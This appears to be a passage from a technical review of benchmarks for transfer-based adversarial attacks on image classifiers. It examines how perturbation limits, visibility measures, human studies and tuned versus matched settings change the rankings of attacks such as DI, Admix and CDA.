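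Zhao and colleagues conclude that stealth may conflict with transfer, because almost all the transfer attacks are more visible than PGD and visibility increases with transfer success. Their table does show that almost all the attacks are more visible than PGD, but for some the difference is tiny. DI's success rate is almost 22 points higher than PGD's, while its PSNR is only 0.1 decibels worse and its LPIPS only 0.001 worse. Its main disadvantage is the extra computation, since it averages five gradients per iteration.

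Support for the second claim depends on the visibility measure. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists are in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. Across all 25 rows, the rank correlation between average success and visibility is 0.72 by FID, but only 0.35 by ΔE, 0.32 by PSNR, 0.16 by LPIPS and 0.04 by SSIM. With so few rows, a correlation below about 0.4 could easily be due to chance. So FID supports a general trade-off, but the other four measures give it little support.

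FID is an unreliable measure of visibility here because its features come from Inception-v3, one of the four victims. Inception-v3 computes its label from those same features, so an attack cannot change the label without changing them. DI's FID is about twice that of PGD, which could mean that its images look worse, or only that it fools Inception-v3 more often (69.8% against 43.6%). The second explanation is more likely, because DI's PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS are nearly the same as PGD's. Calculating FID with a network that is neither a victim nor similar to one would help to settle this.

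FID also describes a set of images, whereas a person usually sees one at a time. CDA's FID is probably so high because it adds a similar pattern to every photograph, which shifts the whole set in one direction. Someone who sees a single CDA image can't know that the others share its pattern.

### A user study with ten students

Zhao and colleagues also asked people to compare the altered images. They altered ten photographs with each of the 24 attacks and formed every possible pair of versions of the same photograph, including pairs in which both images came from the same attack. This gave 300 pairs per photograph and 3,000 in total. Ten graduate students who knew about adversarial examples said whether the left or right image had higher visual quality, or whether the two were similar. Images from the generator attacks were rated worst. Images from attacks in the same category were generally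 harder to tell apart than images from different categories.

The result for generators agrees with most of the measures and is probably right. Finer rankings are less certain. If the students shared the 3,000 pairs between them, any two attacks were compared only ten times, once per photograph. If two attacks produced images of equal quality and the students always chose one image over the other, a split of 8 to 2 or more extreme would occur about 11% of the time by chance. The paper does not make clear whether every student judged every pair. If they did, there would be more judgements but still only ten photographs.

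An attacker would want to know whether someone who sees a single image, without the original and without expecting an attack, would suspect anything. The students instead compared two altered images, so they could prefer one while finding both obviously damaged or seeing nothing wrong with either. People who know what adversarial noise looks like are also likely to notice it sooner than most.

### Halving the limit

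Zhao and colleagues repeated their main tests at a limit of 8 and state that their findings still hold. For some attacks the results are completely different:

| Attack | DenseNet-121, limit 16 | DenseNet-121, limit 8 | Four victims, limit 16 | Four victims, limit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.6% | 53.9% | 54.3% | 36.3% |
| DI | 99.0% | 91.6% | 76.2% | 62.8% |
| RFA, weak training | 99.1% | 92.9% | 87.0% | 73.6% |
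| RFA, strong training | 77.7% | 22.7% | 75.2% | 23.1% |
| GAPF | 99.6% | 93.5% | 92.7% | 65.6% |
| CDA | 99.2% | 45.4% | 94.6% | 41.3% |
| GAP | 82.1% | 39.4% | 67.4% | 34.2% |

At a limit of 16, DI and CDA look equally good on DenseNet-121 because both succeed almost every time. At a limit of 8, DI leads by 46 points, and the generators CDA and GAP both fall below plain PGD on this victim. On average over the four victims, CDA drops from first to twentieth among the 25 rows, while DI rises from tenth to fifth.

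Zhao and colleagues explain the collapse of the strongly trained RFA. Its surrogate was trained to resist perturbations of up to 8, so an attack with that limit can do little against it. They don't explain CDA's drop. One possibility is that CDA's pattern has to be strong enough to mask the object in the photograph, and at half strength it isn't. This can't be true of all generators, since GAPF loses only six points on DenseNet-121.

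Several of their findings still hold. DI leads the input-augmentation attacks, PI beats NI and MI, FIA and NAA lead the feature attacks, and the vision transformer is the hardest of the four victims to attack. But the claim that attacks with a new surrogate or generator almost always outperform the rest becomes even weaker. At a limit of 8, DI has a higher average than four of the five generators and also beats SGM, LinBP and DSM. The statement that the findings hold is therefore fair for comparisons within most categories but wrong for this comparison across categories.

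The visibility results are similarly mixed. At a limit of 8, generators still have some of the lowest PSNRs, but CDA's LPIPS is now slightly better than MI's. CDA's FID also falls from 1,098.6 to 75.6, which is lower than FIA's and IAA's.

MI's poor PSNR at a limit of 16 may not be typical of momentum attacks. Halving the limit raises PSNR by 5.9 decibels for both NI and PI, close to the 6 expected if every change shrank by half. For MI, PSNR rises by 7.3 decibels, which takes it from clearly more visible than NI to slightly less visible. An unreported difference in settings, perhaps the step size, could have caused this discrepancy.

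The tests at 8 also leave out all the defences, even AT and FD, which were built for changes of up to that size.

### A proposal to use a limit of 4

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, want to go further and make an untargeted attack with a limit of 4 the primary test of transfer. (Hanrui Wang is not the Wang of TransferAttack.) They argue that a change of 16 can damage an image so badly that many networks fail on it, even if they share no weakness. A high success rate would then measure how much the attack degraded the image. A small limit makes such damage less likely.

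An experiment to show the difference used attacks from the TransferAttack software, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and three newer networks, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B, as victims. It used 500 images that every network had labelled correctly before the attacks.

| Attack | Average success, limit 16 | Average success, limit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% |
| FAP | 17.1% | 5.7% |
| P2FA | 30.2% | 5.5% |
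| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% |
| AWT | 50.2% | 8.1% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% |

At 4, every attack still fooled the surrogate on at least 94% of images, so the attacks themselves worked and only the transfer failed.

These figures don't show that damage to the image caused OPS's success at a limit of 16. PGD had the same limit and succeeded on 6.2% of images, so a change of up to 16 levels is not enough by itself to make these networks fail. OPS might change more of the image than PGD, but Hanrui Wang and colleagues don't report PSNR or any similar measure for this comparison. They also don't test random noise. Moving every pixel value up or down by 16 at random would give the largest possible MSE at that limit. If such noise fooled the networks on only a few percent of images, the damage would explain very little of OPS's 71.9% success rate.

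Their second piece of evidence is that PGD averages 78.5% at a limit of 16 when the surrogate is an adversarially trained Swin-B. They take this as a sign that the usual test overestimates transfer. The result shows how much the choice of surrogate matters. But perturbations from a robust surrogate could also transfer well because they exploit features that many networks share, which would be genuine transfer by the paper's own definition.

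Better reasons for testing at 4 are that many defended ImageNet networks are built to resist perturbations of that size and that smaller changes are presumably harder to see. But the attacks also become harder to tell apart. The gap between the best and worst attack shrinks from almost 66 points to 11.5, and MEF, AWT and BFA are within two points of each other. On a single victim with 500 images, a success rate of 8% has a margin of error of about 2.4 points. A benchmark at 4 would therefore need many more images than one at 16 to rank the same attacks.

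For targeted attacks, Hanrui Wang and colleagues themselves consider a limit of 4 too strict, since almost every attack scores zero. They recommend keeping the limit at 16 for these attacks, because noise that merely damages an image is unlikely to produce one particular wrong label. OPS averages 11.7% in that test, and no other attack reaches 2%.

Some kinds of transfer still work at a limit of 4. Hanrui Wang and colleagues also attack purifiers. Their method, PGDTransfer, runs PGD through a fast diffusion-based purifier and averages gradients over its random noise. At a limit of 4, it averages 80.4% over eight other purifiers and the undefended classifier. However, the classifier behind all the purifiers is the same ResNet-50 that the attacker used. This fairly tests whether purifiers share weaknesses, but the result can't be compared with the 14.3% for OPS, which was tested on a classifier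 that wasn't used to create the attack.

### Do people notice?

The experiments at a limit of 4 involved no human subjects, so they can't show whether people overlook changes of that size. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) offers a careful way to find out, but applied it to a different kind of attack. The six "unrestricted" attacks it tested have no limit on the change to each pixel value and are designed instead to make changes that look natural. Three recolour the image and three use diffusion models to redraw it.

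Each of the 346 participants who passed the screening rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). They saw one image at a time and did not necessarily see the original of each altered image. Before starting, they had to pass a colour blindness test and a test of whether they understood the task. Hidden attention checks removed people who clicked through without looking.

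Fazlija and colleagues count an attack as imperceptible only if its average rating is within 0.2 points of the average for real photographs. They use an equivalence test, which requires evidence that the difference is small. An ordinary test requires evidence that a difference exists, so researchers with too few participants would find none and could wrongly conclude that the attack is invisible.

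All six attacks failed. The best, AdvPP, averaged −0.52, while the real photographs shown with it averaged 0.59. The worst, NCF, averaged −1.69 against 1.03. Earlier papers had described attacks of this kind as imperceptible, often based on small surveys or none at all. The attacks had to fool an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which may have required larger changes than fooling an ordinary network.

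This is not direct evidence about PGD or DI at perturbation limits of 4, 8 or 16, because recolouring a wall looks quite different from adding fine noise, but it does weaken the case for replacing human judgments with automatic measures. When Fazlija and colleagues combined eight such measures into one score, NCF ranked first, although people had found it the easiest attack to spot. They also compared 15 measures with human ratings image by image. The most consistent measure, TOPIQ, rarely had a correlation above 0.3, and for three of the attacks its correlation was close to zero.

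Their results also give a reason to doubt the supposed trade-off with stealth, in which an image must look worse to transfer better. For each altered image, they counted how many of four other networks it fooled and compared the count with how people thought it looked. The rank correlations for the six attacks ranged from −0.16 to 0.08, so images that transferred better were hardly more noticeable. However, they compared images made by the same attack, whereas Zhao and colleagues compared different attacks, so they could both be right.

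A SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack. Testing PGD, DI and CDA at limits of 4, 8 and 16 would take nine studies and cost less than £2,000, which seems a modest price for finding out whether people can see perturbations at the field's customary limit.

### Plotting success against visibility

No single limit is right for every purpose, and the ranking of attacks can change with the limit. Evaluators can instead run each attack at many limits and plot its success rate against a measure of visibility. One attack is clearly better than another if it succeeds more often at the same visibility.

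The tables at limits of 8 and 16 already contain two points of such a curve for each attack. DI at a limit of 8 and MI at a limit of 16 both average 62.8% success on the four undefended victims, but DI's images have a PSNR of 33.4 and an LPIPS of 0.062, while MI's have 24.9 and 0.290. DI gets the same average success with a far smaller change to the image, although it uses 25 times as many gradients. On individual victims, DI is better against DenseNet-121 and VGG-19, and MI is better against Inception-v3 and the vision transformer.

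Comparing CDA and DI at equal PSNR instead of an equal limit could reverse their ranking. At a limit of 16, CDA has a success rate of 94.6% and DI 76.2%. To match DI's PSNR of 28.0, CDA would need a limit of about 10.5. Linear interpolation between CDA's results at 8 and 16 gives a success rate of roughly 58% at that limit, 18 points below DI's. The true relationship may not be linear, but testing CDA at that limit would be easy because a trained generator needs only a different clipping value.

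Petrov and Hospedales had already warned in 2019 that an attack may transfer better merely because it changes the image more, and they used SSIM alongside the clipping limits described earlier. Clipping a finished image puts iterative attacks at a disadvantage, so newer tests should run each attack afresh at every limit. An iterative attack can adjust other pixels to make up for the limit, but only if the limit applies from the start. For one-step FGSM, clipping afterwards makes no difference, because clipping a change of 100 to 10 gives the same image that FGSM would produce with a limit of 10.

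Researchers can also fix visibility and let the limit vary. Hanrui Wang and colleagues did this for DiffBreak, which attacks purifiers and restricts LPIPS instead of the largest pixel change. They set its LPIPS bound to 0.0258, the value PGDTransfer reached at a pixel-change limit of 4. DiffBreak then averaged 58.1% and PGDTransfer 80.4%. This is fairer than comparing an attack that has a pixel limit with one that doesn't.

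The measure used for a curve's horizontal axis can change which attack ranks best. Strongly trained RFA would look poor if success were plotted against PSNR but excellent against SSIM. Once a measure becomes standard, researchers may also design attacks that score well on it without being harder to see. LPIPS seems especially vulnerable to this because it relies on a neural network, which an attack could fool along with the victim model. Plotting success against both PSNR and SSIM would at least reveal cases like RFA, where the two measures give different rankings, and human ratings at a few points on each curve would show which measure better matches what people see.

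The pixel limit is still useful for testing defences designed to resist changes up to a stated size. For a network trained to withstand 8, the natural test is a limit of 8, whether or not people can see the changes. For comparing attacks, a curve from 2 to 16 in steps of 2 takes eight runs instead of one, which is practical for most attacks. It would also avoid the ceiling effect that made DI and CDA look the same on DenseNet-121.

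## Equal settings, tuned settings and conflicting rankings

Plotting success against visibility avoids having to choose a single perturbation limit, but attacks have many other settings. An experimenter can give every attack the same values or run each attack at the values that work best for it. Either choice can be defended as fair, but the two can produce opposite rankings of the same two attacks.

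### Matched and tuned comparisons

Almost every iterative attack shares some settings, such as the number of iterations, while other settings are specific to one method, such as the range of sizes in DI or the strength of the added image in Admix. Here s stands for the shared settings, h for the method-specific ones, and S for the transfer success rate.

A matched comparison fixes the shared settings at a common value, s₀. The method-specific settings usually stay at their customary values, h⁰:

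matched: S_A(s₀, h⁰_A) against S_B(s₀, h⁰_B)

In a tuned comparison, the experimenter tries n combinations of settings for each attack, within the same perturbation limit and the same budget of gradient evaluations, and keeps the best:

tuned: max S_A(s, h_A) against max S_B(s, h_B), each over n trials

Comparing attacks under equal settings is better for showing whether one technique beats another. Tuning each attack shows how strong it can become, which matters more to a defender.

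Tuning the shared settings makes no difference if the same values are best for both attacks. Zhao and colleagues say that this is generally true within their categories. TA-Bench contains a clear exception, if the surrogate itself counts as a shared setting. Li and colleagues ran SGM (which favours gradients through skip connections) and LinBP (which treats ReLU as linear in the backward pass) from several surrogates, on top of their strong combined backbone. The figures below are average success rates on the other nine networks, with a limit of 5 on the L2 norm of the perturbation:

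| Surrogate | Backbone alone | SGM | LinBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.9% | 61.4% | 51.4% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 24.3% | 42.3% | 2.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 54.3% | 67.8% | 69.1% |

With ResNet-50, the usual shared surrogate, SGM scores ten points higher than LinBP, and LinBP looks worse than adding nothing. But both attacks do best with ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, as the surrogate, and there LinBP scores 1.4 points higher than SGM. The ranking of the two attacks therefore differs between a matched comparison on ResNet-50 and a comparison tuned over surrogates.

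The result of a matched comparison can depend on the chosen setting, a problem partly solved by repeating the comparison at several common values. In the experiment described earlier, DI and TI led at 1, 5 and 20 copies, so that result doesn't depend on which of these counts the experimenter picks. If the ranking changes between values, it is worth reporting where.

Tuned comparisons have a different weakness, because the same number of trials can search one attack's settings more thoroughly than another's. Ten trials cover DI's range of sizes rather well, but an attack with four settings of its own needs 16 just to test two values of each in every combination. The attack with more settings might therefore lose even if its best possible score is higher. It helps to plot each attack's best score so far against the number of trials, to show whether either was still improving when the search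 stopped.

### Customary values in a matched benchmark

TransferAttackEval mainly compares attacks under matched settings. Zhao and colleagues equalised the settings they considered most important: the number of iterations, the number of copies of each input, the layer for feature attacks and the training limit for generators. They chose five copies to balance attack strength against computation, since every input-augmentation attack kept improving with more.

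The remaining settings have their usual values, such as a maximum enlargement of 10% for DI and a mixing strength of 0.2 for Admix. These choices matter because each attack becomes plain PGD when its setting is zero, and presumably stops working when the setting is so large that the object becomes unrecognisable. The best value for each attack lies in between, and TransferAttackEval does not show how close 10% and 0.2 are to the best values.

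The VGG-19 result, 99.1% for DI and 83.5% for Admix, therefore compares one version of resizing with one version of mixing. Tuning against VGG-19 could narrow this gap but barely widen it, because DI has less than a point left to gain. At a perturbation limit of 8, DI scores 92.6% and Admix 70.1%, so both attacks have room to improve. Admix is also no longer last at this limit, because it beats SI by six points on VGG-19, after trailing it by two at a limit of 16.

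Customary values can also make a comparison unfair, because one research team may have searched widely for a good value while another took the first one that worked. A benchmark that copies both values from the original papers keeps the more thorough team's advantage, even if it runs every attack for the same number of iterations. IAA's automated search, described earlier, is the most obvious case.

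### How tuning inflates a score

Tuning tends to inflate an attack's reported score if the experimenter uses the same test to pick the best setting and to score it, because luck is part of what makes a setting look best.

Suppose an attack has ten settings that are all equally good, each with a true success rate of 50%. The experimenter measures each one on its own random sample of 1,000 images. The standard error of each measurement is about 1.58 points, and the highest of ten independent normal values lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean. The winning setting will therefore look about 2.4 points better than it is:

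bias ≈ 1.54 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 2.4 percentage points

The bias grows slowly with the number of settings and shrinks with the number of images:

| Equally good settings tried | 500 images each | 1,000 images each | 5,000 images each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 points | 1.3 points | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 3.4 points | 2.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 5.6 points | 4.0 points | 1.8 points |

In practice, experimenters test all settings on the same images, which makes the bias smaller. An unusually easy set of images raises all ten scores together and doesn't favor any one setting. If every pair of settings gives the same outcome on 90% of the images, their scores have a correlation of 0.8. This multiplies the bias by √(1 − 0.8), reducing it from 2.4 points to about 1.1. The bias is smaller still if one setting is clearly better than the rest, since luck then has little influence on the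 choice.

A bias of one or two points is still comparable to many published gains. Suppose researchers try ten settings of their new attack but run an old attack once, at its default. If the two attacks are equally good, the new one will seem better by the full amount of the bias. Trying ten settings of each would make the comparison fair on average if their scores vary by similar amounts, though both scores would still be too high.

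### Separate images and separate victims

Testing on fresh images removes this kind of luck, but settings can also be overfitted to the victim networks. Suppose that using a certain layer in FIA, which attacks the features at a chosen layer, raises its score by five points on VGG-19 and lowers it by five on a vision transformer. If all the victims used for tuning are convolutional networks, tuning will select that layer, and the gain on those networks will be just as large on new images. But the same setting will do worse against a transformer, and someone attacking an unknown network can't know in advance whether it is one.

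The remedy is to divide the available networks into surrogates, validation victims and test victims. The experimenter chooses the settings that work best on the validation victims, then runs the attack on the test victims without further changes. A real attacker could do much the same, since anyone can download public classifiers and practise on them. The test victims need to have substantially different architectures from the validation victims. VGG-16 and VGG-19, for example, are so similar that tuning on one and testing on the other would hardly count as a separate test.

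With only four victims, the experimenter could tune on three and test on the fourth, repeating this until each victim has been left out once. This requires no more attack runs than ordinary tuning, because each adversarial image can be evaluated on all four networks, but the chosen settings may differ between rounds.

In TransferAttackEval, Zhao and colleagues seem to have chosen their common settings partly from results on the undefended victims that appear in the main table. The resulting bias is probably small, because they compared only a few values of each setting and used 5,000 images. Some differences were also too large to be chance, such as the poor results from the last group of layers in ResNet-50. They did not use most of the defences to choose the settings.

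### How TA-Bench chose its settings

Li and colleagues came closer to the full procedure in 2023. They tuned the methods that change the loss, the backward pass or the surrogate on 500 images outside the test set, separately for each surrogate. They used their ten main networks for this tuning, and the victims in their main results come from the same ten. They then tested the attacks on fifteen other networks that they had not used for tuning.

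They report that their conclusions also held on the fifteen new victims, with one exception. On the original networks, the best attack was SE, which treats the layers of a single vision transformer as an ensemble. It averaged 81.4% from DeiT-B, just ahead of LinBP from ConvNeXt-B at 81.2%. On the new victims, LinBP came first. The original 0.2-point lead was weak evidence that SE was better, and the new group may also contain a different mix of architectures. The change still shows why the general pattern in a table is more reliable than which attack ranks first.

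TA-Bench chose its backbone differently, by searching a grid of combinations of random transformations and momentum rules. It left each component's settings at their defaults because tuning them all would have taken too much computation. Each attack used one transformed copy per iteration. The three best combinations differed only in their momentum rule, with average success rates of 57.58% for PI, 57.55% for NI and 57.54% for MI. In TransferAttackEval, where these rules ran without any random transformations, PI beat MI by seven points. The choice of momentum rule evidently matters much less once the attack has a strong set of transformations, though TA-Bench's longer runs and smaller perturbation limit could also have narrowed the gap.

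In TA-Bench, the attacker also doesn't control the victim's preprocessing. Each victim resizes and crops the image in its usual way before classifying it. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, this step reduced plain I-FGSM's average success rate from 13.8% to 12.2%. Many earlier papers skipped it.

### Gains that TA-Bench did not confirm

Some negative results come from matched comparisons. VT, IR and TAIG all compute gradients on several randomly changed images, but their inventors credit the attacks' success to other features. IR discourages interactions between different parts of the perturbation, and TAIG uses integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path towards the image. For each attack, Li and colleagues built a control with the same random changes and the same number of gradients, but without the credited feature. IR's control dropped random patches of the perturbation, and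 TAIG's dimmed the image and added noise. All three controls did better than the corresponding attacks.

The other negative results come from the tuned methods. Here is how some of them did from ResNet-50 with a perturbation limit of 8, first with plain I-FGSM as the backbone and then with the strong combination:

| Method added | I-FGSM backbone | Gain | Strong backbone | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
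| None | 12.2% | – | 64.3% | – |
| SGM | 27.4% | +15.2 | 68.0% | +3.7 |
| FIA | 31.5% | +19.3 | 61.8% | −2.5 |
| NAA | 29.7% | +17.5 | 62.0% | −2.3 |
| LGV | 25.2% | +13.0 | 68.2% | +3.9 |
| RFA | 52.5% | +40.3 | 57.0% | −7.3 |
| DRA | 51.5% | +39.2 | 48.9% | −15.4 |
| MoreBayesian | 36.6% | +24.4 | 72.9% | +8.6 |

The two methods with the largest gains on the weak backbone, RFA and DRA, do the most harm on the strong one. DRA, which fine-tunes the surrogate so that the attack pushes images away from the distribution of the originals, even performs slightly worse in absolute terms with the better backbone. Both methods may do harm there because they already smooth the surrogate's gradients, which leaves little for random transformations to improve. MoreBayesian (MBA in TransferAttack) keeps a useful gain on both backbones, but Li and colleagues invented it themselves, so an independent check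 would be welcome.

FIA and NAA also lose their gains on the strong backbone. Averaged over all ten surrogates, NAA raises success by 19 points when added to I-FGSM but lowers it by 0.2 points when added to the strong backbone. This suggests that simple random transformations can provide much of FIA's benefit. It is consistent with FIA's high score in TransferAttackEval, where the alternative was plain PGD.

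The negative results are fairly convincing because the methods had tuned settings and the backbone had default ones, which should have favoured the methods if anything. But the tuning can't have been perfect. LinBP becomes almost the same as the plain attack if the attacker applies it only near the last layer, so a thorough search should find a setting that does nearly as well. Yet from EfficientNetV2-M, under the same limit of 8, it scored 9.9% against the backbone's 47.0%. Either the search did not include such mild versions or the best setting for one backbone was a bad one for the other. TA-Bench therefore shows only that these methods did not help at the settings tested.

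Generators also lost their usual lead in TA-Bench, which tested them and the strong iterative combination with the same ResNet-152. This avoids the difference in surrogates that complicates TransferAttackEval. The iterative combination averaged 68.9%, against 47.1% for GAPF, 31.8% for BIA and 30.0% for CDA. GAPF beat the combination only on VGG-19, by a small margin. The generators used their original implementations without new tuning. The perturbation limit was 8, at which CDA also did badly in TransferAttackEval.

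In TA-Bench, Li and colleagues also recommend using vision transformers as surrogates, since these gave many attacks their best average result. SGM on the strong backbone had an average success rate of 71.2% with ViT-B and 68.0% with ResNet-50. But the better surrogate depends on the victim. Against VGG-19, the success rate was 97.3% with ResNet-50 and 71.7% with ViT-B.

TransferAttack, which is newer and much larger, reports no similar search for better settings. The 2026 paper on BMAT gave PGD more iterations to match BMAT's compute, but that changed only one setting of one old attack.

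### DI and Admix change places

The difference between these approaches probably explains the sharpest conflict between the two largest benchmarks. Both use ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation limit of 16. DI is the best of the five input-augmentation attacks in TransferAttackEval, and Admix is the worst. In TransferAttack, where DI goes by the name DIM, Admix beats it clearly:

| Victim | Benchmark | DI | Admix | DI's lead |
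|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | TransferAttackEval | 99.1% | 83.5% | +15.6 |
| VGG-16 | TransferAttack | 71.0% | 79.9% | −8.9 |
| Inception-v3 | TransferAttackEval | 69.8% | 53.4% | +16.4 |
| Inception-v3 | TransferAttack | 57.1% | 67.7% | −10.6 |
| Vision transformer | TransferAttackEval | 36.9% | 26.5% | +10.4 |
| Vision transformer | TransferAttack | 27.5% | 32.5% | −5.0 |

The order of Admix and DIM also reverses on Inception-v3 and the vision transformer, which appear in both benchmarks, so the use of VGG-16 in one and VGG-19 in the other is not the reason. In TransferAttack, Admix scores higher than DIM on all twelve networks other than the surrogate, although some of the gaps on the defences are tiny.

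Chance does not explain the conflicting rankings either. With 1,000 images, the margin of error for the difference on VGG-16 is less than four points, even without a paired test. TransferAttackEval has five times as many images and a larger gap.

Several other things differ:

| | TransferAttackEval | TransferAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Copies per iteration | 5 for each attack | 1 for DIM, probably 15 for Admix |
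| Iterations | 50 | 10 |
| Gradients per image | 250 for each attack | 10 for DIM, probably 150 for Admix |
| Backbone | PGD | MI-FGSM |
| Version of Admix | Mixing only | Probably mixing and dimming |
| Images | 5,000 that four convolutional networks label correctly | 1,000 from a standard ImageNet-compatible set |
| ResNet-50 weights | Not specified | Probably the newer, more robust weights |

The count of 15 copies comes from Liu and Wang, not from Wang and colleagues, so the version that ran in TransferAttack could differ.

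### The number of copies is the most likely cause

If that count is right, Admix used 15 times as many gradients as DIM in TransferAttack. When DI went from one copy to 20 in the earlier experiment, its success rate rose by 11 points. A gain that large would overturn Admix's 8.9-point lead on VGG-16, but the earlier experiment used a different surrogate and victim, so the gain may differ here.

TransferAttack's table supports this explanation. DEM, which averages gradients over several resized copies of an image, scores 93.1% on VGG-16, 13.2 points more than Admix. It leads Admix by 23.3 points on Inception-v3 and 15.7 on the vision transformer. These leads are about as large as DI's in TransferAttackEval, or larger. Resizing with several copies therefore beats mixing in both benchmarks, even though they also differ in backbone, iterations, images and weights. However, DEM's extra resizing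 factors may account for some of its success.

TA-Bench offers some indirect evidence from the opposite setting, where every method uses one copy per iteration. Its best combination includes DI but not Admix. Adding SI's dimming to that combination lowered average success by 0.7 points, and adding Admix, which always includes SI in TA-Bench, lowered it by 1.7 points. Li and colleagues suspect that mixing or dimming an image distorts it too much when its perturbation has already lost some patches. Admix might therefore do better in a simpler combination.

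### What the other differences could do

The dimmed copies could matter almost as much as the number of copies. In TransferAttack, dimming alone raises MI-FGSM's success rate on VGG-16 from 57.9% to 70.2%. This 12.3-point gain is larger than Admix's lead over DIM. Zhao and colleagues tested Admix without dimming, while TransferAttack's version probably includes it. Gains from separate techniques rarely add up exactly, so it's hard to say how much Admix would lose without dimming.

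The surrogate's weights could also matter. Training with stronger augmentation may make a network more robust to altered images. If that augmentation included mixtures of photographs, Admix's copies would be more like the surrogate's training data and might produce more useful gradients. This is speculative, though in Liu and Wang's tests at fixed copy counts, DIM was ahead with Swin as the surrogate and Admix was ahead with FasterNet, if the odd FasterNet result can be trusted.

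The number of iterations seems less likely to reverse the order by itself, because DI and TI, with five copies each, performed best across the whole range of iterations in TransferAttackEval. But the number of iterations interacts with the number of copies. With one copy, DI gets only ten random views of the image in ten iterations, compared with 50 in 50 iterations. On average, three of those ten views are unchanged, because DI resizes the image with a probability of 0.7. Using a single copy is therefore probably a bigger disadvantage in TransferAttack's short runs than in longer ones.

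The backbone is an even less likely explanation. When Zhao and colleagues added MI to attacks from other categories, the order within each category stayed largely the same. The choice of images is unlikely to matter much either. The victim model may misclassify some TransferAttack images before any attack, but these count as successes for both DIM and Admix unless an attack makes the model classify them correctly. This narrows the gap between the two scores without changing which is higher.

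### Experiments that would separate the causes

The first experiment should run DIM with 15 copies in TransferAttack and change nothing else. If DIM beats Admix, the unequal number of copies is enough to explain the reversal. The run would compute 150,000 gradients for 1,000 images, which would take about 20 minutes at the speed Liu and Wang report. The opposite test would run DI with one copy and Admix with all 15 in TransferAttackEval, to see whether Admix wins there too.

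Other runs could then test each difference separately:

| Difference | Could it reverse the order? | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | Very plausibly | Run both attacks with 1, 5 and 15 copies |
| Dimming in Admix | Plausibly | Run Admix with 15 mixed copies, with and without dimming |
| Surrogate weights | Possibly | Run both attacks from the old and the new ResNet-50 weights |
| Iterations | Probably not alone | Run both for 10 and 50 iterations with the same step size |
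| Backbone | Probably not | Run both on PGD and on MI-FGSM |
| Images | Very unlikely | Run both on each benchmark's photographs |
| VGG-16 or VGG-19 | No | Test the same adversarial images on both networks |

Except in the rows on copies and dimming, each experiment should give both attacks the same number of copies. Otherwise a difference in copies, the largest suspected cause, would be present in every run. Starting from both TransferAttack's settings and TransferAttackEval's would also be sensible, because a change that matters at ten iterations may hardly matter at 50.

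These experiments could explain the conflict, but they would still compare 10% resizing with mixing at a strength of 0.2. A tuned comparison could give each attack 150 gradients per image and ten trials. The experimenter could use ten iterations with 15 copies or 50 iterations with three, and could vary the range of sizes for DI and the strength of mixing for Admix. MobileNet-v2 and PiT could be the validation victims, with a separate set of 500 images, and Inception-v3, VGG-16 and Swin could be the test victims. Tuning would take less than two hours per attack at the same speed, and the comparison would show whether mixing can compete with resizing when both are tuned equally.
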